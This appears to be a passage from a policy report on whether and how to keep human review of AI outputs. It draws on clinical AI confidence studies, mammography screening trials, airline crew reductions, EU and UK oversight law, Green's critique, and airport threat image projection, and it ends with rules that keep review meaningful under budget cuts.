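An organisation can also apply the break-even rule case by case and review only the doubtful outputs. This *selective review* can make a human check worthwhile when checking every output is not. Suppose that 0.5% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that the software can flag 100 doubtful ones, of which 4% are wrong. Those 100 contain four of the five errors. Reviewing all 1,000 would lose about $7,000, while reviewing only the flagged 100 would gain about $1,400.

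How much labour it saves depends on whether the AI knows when it is likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, studied this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. Answers below a threshold would go to a clinician, and the hospital would accept the rest unread. Overall accuracy is then:

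accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of answers accepted unread, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system had to show with 95% confidence that accuracy would be at least 76%. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

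| | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest h at which the system still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needed about a quarter less review because its confidence better predicted its mistakes. A buyer who compared only accuracy scores would have missed this.

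Selective review also makes errors easier for the reviewer to catch, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. If Sonnet 5 was equally accurate on both halves of the cases, slightly more than half of the answers it sent to a clinician were wrong, compared with about a quarter of all its answers.

But no clinician took part in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, and the last row of the table shows how much worse reviewing each system could tolerate. A hospital that rushed its clinicians would have much less room for error with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5.

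The saving in labour also shrinks quickly as standards rise. When the researchers raised the target to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its answers to a person. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to send all of them even at a 76% target, because it used only five levels of confidence and none was a good enough threshold. About one in six of the Sonnet 5 answers that would have skipped human review was wrong. A hospital that accepted those answers would need another way to find the errors, such as the random human marking that Texas uses for its exams.

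### Replacing the second reader of mammograms

Breast screening lets us compare adopting software before testing it with testing it first. In 1998 the FDA approved *computer-aided detection*, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software cost more than $400 million a year.

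Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 mammograms read with detection software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. They caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. That drop was statistically significant, but the researchers advise caution because it comes from a subgroup. The study also did not assign mammograms at random.

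The software had done well in laboratory tests on selected images. In practice, on the most optimistic estimate, for every 1,000 women it would help find one extra cancer and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist had to recognise the one useful mark and dismiss the rest. Fenton, in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the study, urged Congress to stop paying for the software and to hold back broad spending on new medical technology until large studies had shown that it worked.

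Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Sweden first ran a trial, MASAI, in which an AI replaced most of the second readings. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious findings. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. If about a tenth of the mammograms scored 10, each was read 1.1 times on average instead of twice, which fits the 44% fall in reading workload.

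The trial had already found more cancers at screening with the AI. The remaining worry was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening is due. They include cancers that the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results in January 2026:

| | AI and mostly one reader | Two readers |
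|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with the AI and 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.41), so the headline claim that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% goes too far. The study was designed to show only that the new method was not more than 20% worse. It narrowly passed that test, with a confidence interval running from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. At the unfavourable end, there would be about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women. The increase in the share of cancers caught at screening was statistically significant.

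This is good evidence that a screening programme can give up most second readings. It doesn't show that those readings were useless, because the AI group had software that pointed out suspicious findings. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't remove the last human check.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, suggests that easing radiologists' workload could free them for other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times. This is the best reason to reduce human checks in a service that is short of staff, but it applies only if the hospital keeps the radiologists.

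### From three pilots to two, and from two to one

Airlines have removed a human check from much riskier work. Many airliners used to fly with a third crew member, often a flight engineer, who helped watch the instruments and look out for other aircraft. In August 1980 the US aviation regulator approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The main pilots' union objected, and in March 1981 President Reagan gave a three-member task force 120 days to decide who was right.

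McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. They expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767, subject to certification. They had held ten days of public hearings, watched crews from the cockpit, and brought in experts from NASA and the Air Force who had no stake in the result.

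The union's side argued that a third person took work off the pilots at busy moments, provided another pair of eyes and could help if a pilot fell ill. The manufacturers and airlines answered that automation had reduced the work, and that a third person with little to do could get bored and distract the others. Each side had studies. A 1969 study by United Air Lines and the union reported that the third crew member spotted more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot.

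Yet the accident record of two-person jets was at least as good as that of three-person jets. Perhaps the pilots would have caught most of those slips in time anyway. If so, the third person did catch slips but prevented few accidents, and an airline that judged the check by the number of slips caught would have overvalued it. The comparison was imperfect because the aircraft differed in more than crew size, but it drew on a lot of flying. Airlines had operated two-person jets since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 these accounted for 42% of scheduled passenger departures.

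McLucas and colleagues thought both sides of the dispute were sincere and refused to treat it as safety against profit. They still urged the regulator to make sure airlines kept up their standards under pressure to cut costs as new competitors entered the market.

Manufacturers have since proposed going further, with one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, required this to be at least as safe as having two pilots at work, and commissioned research from the Dutch and German aerospace centres.

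Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. One problem is noticing that the lone pilot has fallen ill. A simulation study suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice, and sensors do not yet match that, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. Another problem is that nobody cross-checks the pilot's decisions. In one simulator exercise, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and corrected it only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. The returning pilot may also be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking.

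These findings do not prove that single-pilot cruising is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could estimate how well those would work. But EASA puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the check, and AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency needs more research and new technology before it can recommend the change. Even the savings were doubtful, because Rutten and colleagues expected an economic benefit only if regulators also relaxed the limits on flying hours, and found no sign that they would.

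### What the break-even rule leaves out

A second pilot is needed mainly for rare emergencies, which an average taken over ordinary cases can miss completely. Suppose that, besides its ordinary errors, the software makes one error in a million cases that does $50 million of harm. This adds $50 of expected harm to every case. The check that lost about $7 a case would then be worth keeping if the reviewer caught just 14% of these disasters. A clean record is weak evidence that such errors won't happen, because at these odds there is a 37% chance of getting through a million cases without one.

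A human check helps against rare disasters only if the reviewer can catch them. Someone who reviews 20,000 cases a year would meet a one-in-a-million error about once in 50 years, and people are bad at finding things they almost never see. If the organisation can foresee a disaster, such as a lethal dose, a fixed limit that the software cannot exceed is probably safer than a tired reviewer. A person is more useful against disasters nobody foresaw, though it is hardest to know how many of those a person would catch.

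Errors can also have a common cause. Robodebt's averaging rule produced the same kind of false debt for hundreds of thousands of people, whereas a careless officer would have harmed only the people whose files they handled. The break-even rule counts the harm from each error separately, so it undervalues a check that exposes the fault behind all of them.

Reviewing a random sample can serve much of that purpose. Suppose a hidden fault causes an error in one case in 1,000, and an agency handles 100,000 cases a year. If reviewers read every case and catch 60% of the errors, they will find one about every six days and cost the agency $500,000 a year. If they read a random 2%, the cost falls to $10,000 and they have a 70% chance of finding at least one error within the year, but the average wait is ten months. Whether that is soon enough depends on how badly the fault harms people in the meantime.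 In either case, someone must then treat the error as a sign of a wider fault, which Australia's benefits department failed to do with Robodebt's false debts.

People may also be owed a hearing, whatever the error rates. Someone accused of fraud can reasonably want to explain themselves to a person who has the power to change the decision, even if the software is right more often than that person. EU data protection law already gives people the right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions and to put their side. More accurate software doesn't provide a hearing, and neither does a reviewer who approves every file unread. An agency could drop the routine approval and spend the money on hearings for those who ask. It would have to tell people plainly that they can ask, and wait before collecting from them, or it would repeat what happened in Michigan.

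Finally, an organisation that removes a check may need to bring it back. If a software update went wrong, a screening programme that had cut its reading by 44% would need nearly 80% more reading time than it now uses to return to two readers. It could not find enough extra radiologists in a week, and the ones it still had might have lost some skill.

The comparison should include the cost of keeping people ready. The agency that gains about $7 a case by dropping its check could have staff do one case in 20 entirely by hand, at $40 each, to stay in practice. That would cost $2 a case across the whole workload, leaving a gain of about $5. If staff needed to do more than about one case in six by hand, the practice would cost more than the agency gained by dropping the check.

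## Which rules keep a human check real when budgets tighten?

An organisation can keep a worthwhile human check but give reviewers too little time to do it properly. Laws that require human oversight of AI could prevent this, but the main ones don't set a minimum review time or a detection rate that reviewers must meet.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains some of the most detailed duties for human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that marks exams or decides who qualifies for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people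 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties cover a reviewer's information, skill and authority. Time might count as "support", but the Act doesn't specify an amount, and Article 26 lets organisations arrange their own resources. A hospital that halved its reviewers' hours could argue that it still complied. Article 14 sets a staffing number only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

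The duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private college could therefore keep using marking software from 2027 for years without being required to have a competent person oversee it.

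The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the duties that apply to those systems.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. A reviewer can, however, take a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them seriously, with exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the article by having somebody click "approve".

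The EU's highest court made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU (2023) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling rests on this finding. So a process can count as automated even when a person makes the final decision, if that person nearly always follows the machine. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff failed to check.

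Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The law enforcement version, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same wording. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Neither condition sets a minimum review time, so a reviewer with four seconds per case could meet both.

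The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, questioned more than 30 employers about recruitment software. These employers often relied on the software without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

In the US, California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny insurance coverage for care as medically unnecessary. Insurers' software must also take account of the patient's own medical history. Arizona's wording is stricter, requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time. If a doctor signed 50 denials in ten seconds, a regulator could argue that no real review took place, but would first have to obtain the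 insurer's records of review times.

### Green's case against oversight duties

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that duties like these can do harm. He collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

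Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. American judges often override risk scores to detain people the software would release. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Some guidance makes matters worse by warning that decisions may count as solely automated if staff agree with the software too often. An agency could satisfy that guidance by having staff change some outputs at random, which would add errors.

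The second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes flawed software easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether the software was good enough.

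The promise of a human check also gives managers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, showing that the use doesn't violate basic rights, that the software is reliable, and that the decision doesn't depend heavily on individual discretion. If people are to oversee the software, the agency would test whether they can, first with members of the public and then with its own staff. A democratic body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology. Where a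 decision needs little discretion and the software has proved trustworthy, Green would let the software decide mostly or entirely alone.

Green's critics and successors tend to accept that oversight often fails, but they are more hopeful about fixing it. Sterz and colleagues set out conditions under which a human overseer can be effective. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS describes as designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would rotate overseers, have several people decide together, and publish their performance test results. The EDPS also reports an experiment with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals that suggests some distrust is warranted. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests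 first.

Green's evidence is stronger against assuming that oversight works than against oversight itself. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. The pooled experiments on people and AI also found gains where people outperformed the AI at the task.

Institutional oversight can also miss cuts to review time made after approval, when money is short. A council might approve software expecting staff to spend three minutes on each case, and the agency might cut that to two minutes a year later. Green asks agencies to keep monitoring after launch, such as by tracking overrides, but the override rate may stay the same even when staff catch a smaller share of errors. Approvers may also want the savings or lack the facts. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that did not mention income averaging.

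*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which tools that gave people direct answers led them to rely on the tools more over time. When the advice later turned wrong, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola therefore wants agencies to test whether staff can still catch failures after long exposure to a system, which a single test before launch would not show.

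### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many airports already test screeners on the job with *threat image projection*, a function of the X-ray machine that shows them fake threats among the real luggage. For cabin bags, the software inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb at a random position in the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

The screener has a limited time to respond. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes three feedback messages. One appears when a screener catches a fake threat, another when the screener misses one, and the third when the screener raises the alarm over a bag with no fake in it, so that staff know to treat the alarm as real. The machine counts the hits and misses on fakes and corrects screeners within seconds of a mistake.

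In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to proposals for radar operators and factory inspectors, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent described as already familiar in 1964. An early American test plan by Maguire and Dunn applied it to a task very close to checking AI. A machine scanned checked luggage and automatically flagged possible explosives, and a screener had to separate real threats from false alarms. Maguire and Dunn wanted to learn whether fake threats would improve screeners' detection and keep it high.

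Many countries now require the method, and it has revealed problems that records of time at work would not show. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study that used the fake-threat data from airport checkpoints to track performance over time. When workload was high, performance fell after ten minutes. Regular breaks might prevent that, but a limit on the daily number of bags alone would not.

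Showing that the method makes flying safer is much harder. Real bombs are extremely rare, and an airport doesn't learn about most of the weapons its screeners miss. The best available measure is how well screeners detect the fakes, which can mislead if the fakes look unrealistic.

Screeners who rated a representative sample of the fake threat images found visible flaws in 24% of them. In a small test with 12 screeners, the way the software blended a threat into the bag also affected how often they found it. Because artificial-looking images might undermine the method, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger gave security officers a simulated screening task in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Suppose screeners catch 95% of the flawed fakes and 75% of the convincing ones. If 24% are flawed, the airport will record a detection rate of about 80%,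 even though screeners catch only 75% of the convincing threats.

Even a perfect fake-threat image is only a picture of a known weapon. An attacker tries to hide the weapon, so covert testers carry real objects through checkpoints. Screeners' scores on the fake images are therefore a better measure of attention than of how many attackers they would stop.

Judging one screener fairly also takes many fakes. A screener who catches 80 out of 100 could have a true detection rate of about 71% to 87%, so an airport that disciplined people over a bad week would often punish them for bad luck.

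### Other ways to protect a check

Seeded tests like these measure whether people catch errors. Other remedies protect reviewers' time or independence, or make failure more expensive for the organisation.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | Evidence | How organisations evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload limit | Caps cases per reviewer | More reviewers or fewer cases | Outlawed the worst quotas in cervical screening | Treat the cap as a target, or reclassify cases |
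| Minimum review time | Delays approval | Wasted minutes on easy cases | Forced slowness did not help people find rare targets | Leave the file open and do something else |
| Seeded tests | Measure detection | Preparing and reviewing test cases | Long use at airports, little proof of greater safety | Plant easy errors |
| Pay independent of the outcome | Removes the reward for one answer | Small if staff already earn salaries | Strong logic, few direct comparisons | Set informal targets |
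| Published reversal rates | Expose decisions that fail on appeal | Low | Revealed wrong insurance denials, but few people appeal | Make appeals difficult |
| Ring-fenced funding | Reserves money for review | Less money for other services | Subsidies shrank California's classes until the state relaxed the terms | Give reviewers other duties |
| Liability | Makes missed errors expensive | Legal costs and insurance | Large settlements, often years late | Blame the reviewer, or settle case by case |
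| Outside inspection | Compares records with practice | Inspectors' pay | Found breaches that laboratories had missed | Prepare for predictable visits |

A minimum review time is a weak guarantee of attention, but it would stop the most extreme cases. If Cigna's doctors had needed to keep each file open for 30 seconds, their 300,000 denials would have taken 2,500 hours instead of about 100. That would have removed much of the saving from not reading the files, and some doctors might have read them.

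Paying reviewers a salary doesn't make them independent if their managers have a preferred answer. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A rule on pay would need to come with a rule that protects reviewers who disagree with the software.

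Some organisations add a second reviewer instead, which the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle". If each reviewer independently catches 80% of errors, two together catch 96%, at twice the labour cost. Their checks are independent only if the second reviewer can't see the first one's verdict and doesn't share the first one's blind spots. The second review is also an obvious thing to cut when money is tight.

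The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how far staff depend on the software. An audit of VioGén, which helps Spanish police assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone can't show whether they trusted it blindly, so an auditor would also have to measure how often they catch its mistakes.

Liability gives an organisation a reason to care about errors that no inspector has found. But it works badly against pressure on this year's budget, because the organisation saves money immediately but may not pay compensation until many years later, as with Robodebt. By then the managers who made the savings may have left their jobs.

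### One hospital under three rules

Suppose a hospital's AI produces 10,000 outputs a week, such as draft replies to patients or suggested test results, and staff spend three minutes reviewing each one. That takes 500 staff hours a week. The hospital then cuts the review budget by 20%, leaving 400 hours. Assume that 100 of the outputs are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they review for three minutes, but only 70% if they have less time.

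If the law requires only that outputs be reviewed, the hospital can spread the 400 hours over all 10,000 outputs, giving each two minutes and 24 seconds. The reviewers then miss 30 errors a week instead of 20, but nobody has broken the law, and the records still show that a qualified person approved every output. If reviewers changed no correct outputs, the override rate would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

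A workload limit of 20 outputs an hour prevents this. In 400 hours a week, staff can review only 8,000 outputs, which leaves 2,000 unreviewed. If the hospital may not release those without review, the queue grows to 24,000 outputs after 12 weeks, or three weeks' work for all the reviewers. Managers and patients will notice, so the hospital has to restore the money, use the AI for less, or ask for an exemption.

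The exemption could do more harm than the hurried reviews. If the hospital releases a random 2,000 outputs unread, 20 errors go through with them and reviewers miss another 16, for a total of 36. If the software can pick out the safest 2,000, and these contain only two errors, the total falls to about 22. A limit on reviewers' workload allows either choice.

A published detection target does. Suppose the law requires the hospital to catch at least 75% of errors across all its outputs, and leaves it to decide how:

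| | Before the cut | Faster reviews | Random 2,000 unread | Safest 2,000 unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 500 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Outputs reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Time for each review | 3 min | 2 min 24 s | 3 min | 3 min |
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 78 |
| Meets the 75% target | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The target permits the one cut that hardly weakens the check. It would also let the hospital buy software that sped up reviews without making them worse. A fixed limit of 20 an hour would block that saving until somebody changed the rule.

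Measuring detection takes little reviewer time at this scale. If the hospital plants 100 errors a week and reviewers spend three minutes on each, the test takes five hours, a little over 1% of the remaining time, plus the work of preparing the cases. After 13 weeks, the 1,300 results are enough to estimate a detection rate of 70% to within about 2.5 percentage points. A hospital that relied on faster reviews would clearly fail. For a single reviewer among a dozen, the margin would be nearly nine points, so the figure is much better for judging the hospital than individual reviewers.

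The hospital could still cheat by planting errors only among the outputs that people review. It could then release a random 2,000 outputs unread and appear to catch 80% of errors. To prevent this, it has to plant errors among the unread outputs too, in proportion to where real errors occur, and count all of those as missed. It would also have to publish how often reviewers change correct outputs, to expose any who reject almost everything.

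The obvious safeguard is to have an outside inspector choose and plant the errors. A hospital that designs its own test has an incentive to make it easy, just as nursing homes that reported their own staffing had an incentive to make it look good. The inspector would need access to the hospital's software.

A workload limit would still be useful as a backstop, because it works from the first day and needs no test cases. It also protects reviewers from being told to meet the detection target by working unpaid hours. But regulators should base the limit on measurements of how detection changes with reviewing speed, which they lacked when they set the limit for cervical slides.

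A government can still lower a published target when money runs out, as New York State did with its class-size target, but it has to make that decision publicly. A hospital whose only duty is to review each case can cut 36 seconds from every review without telling anyone.
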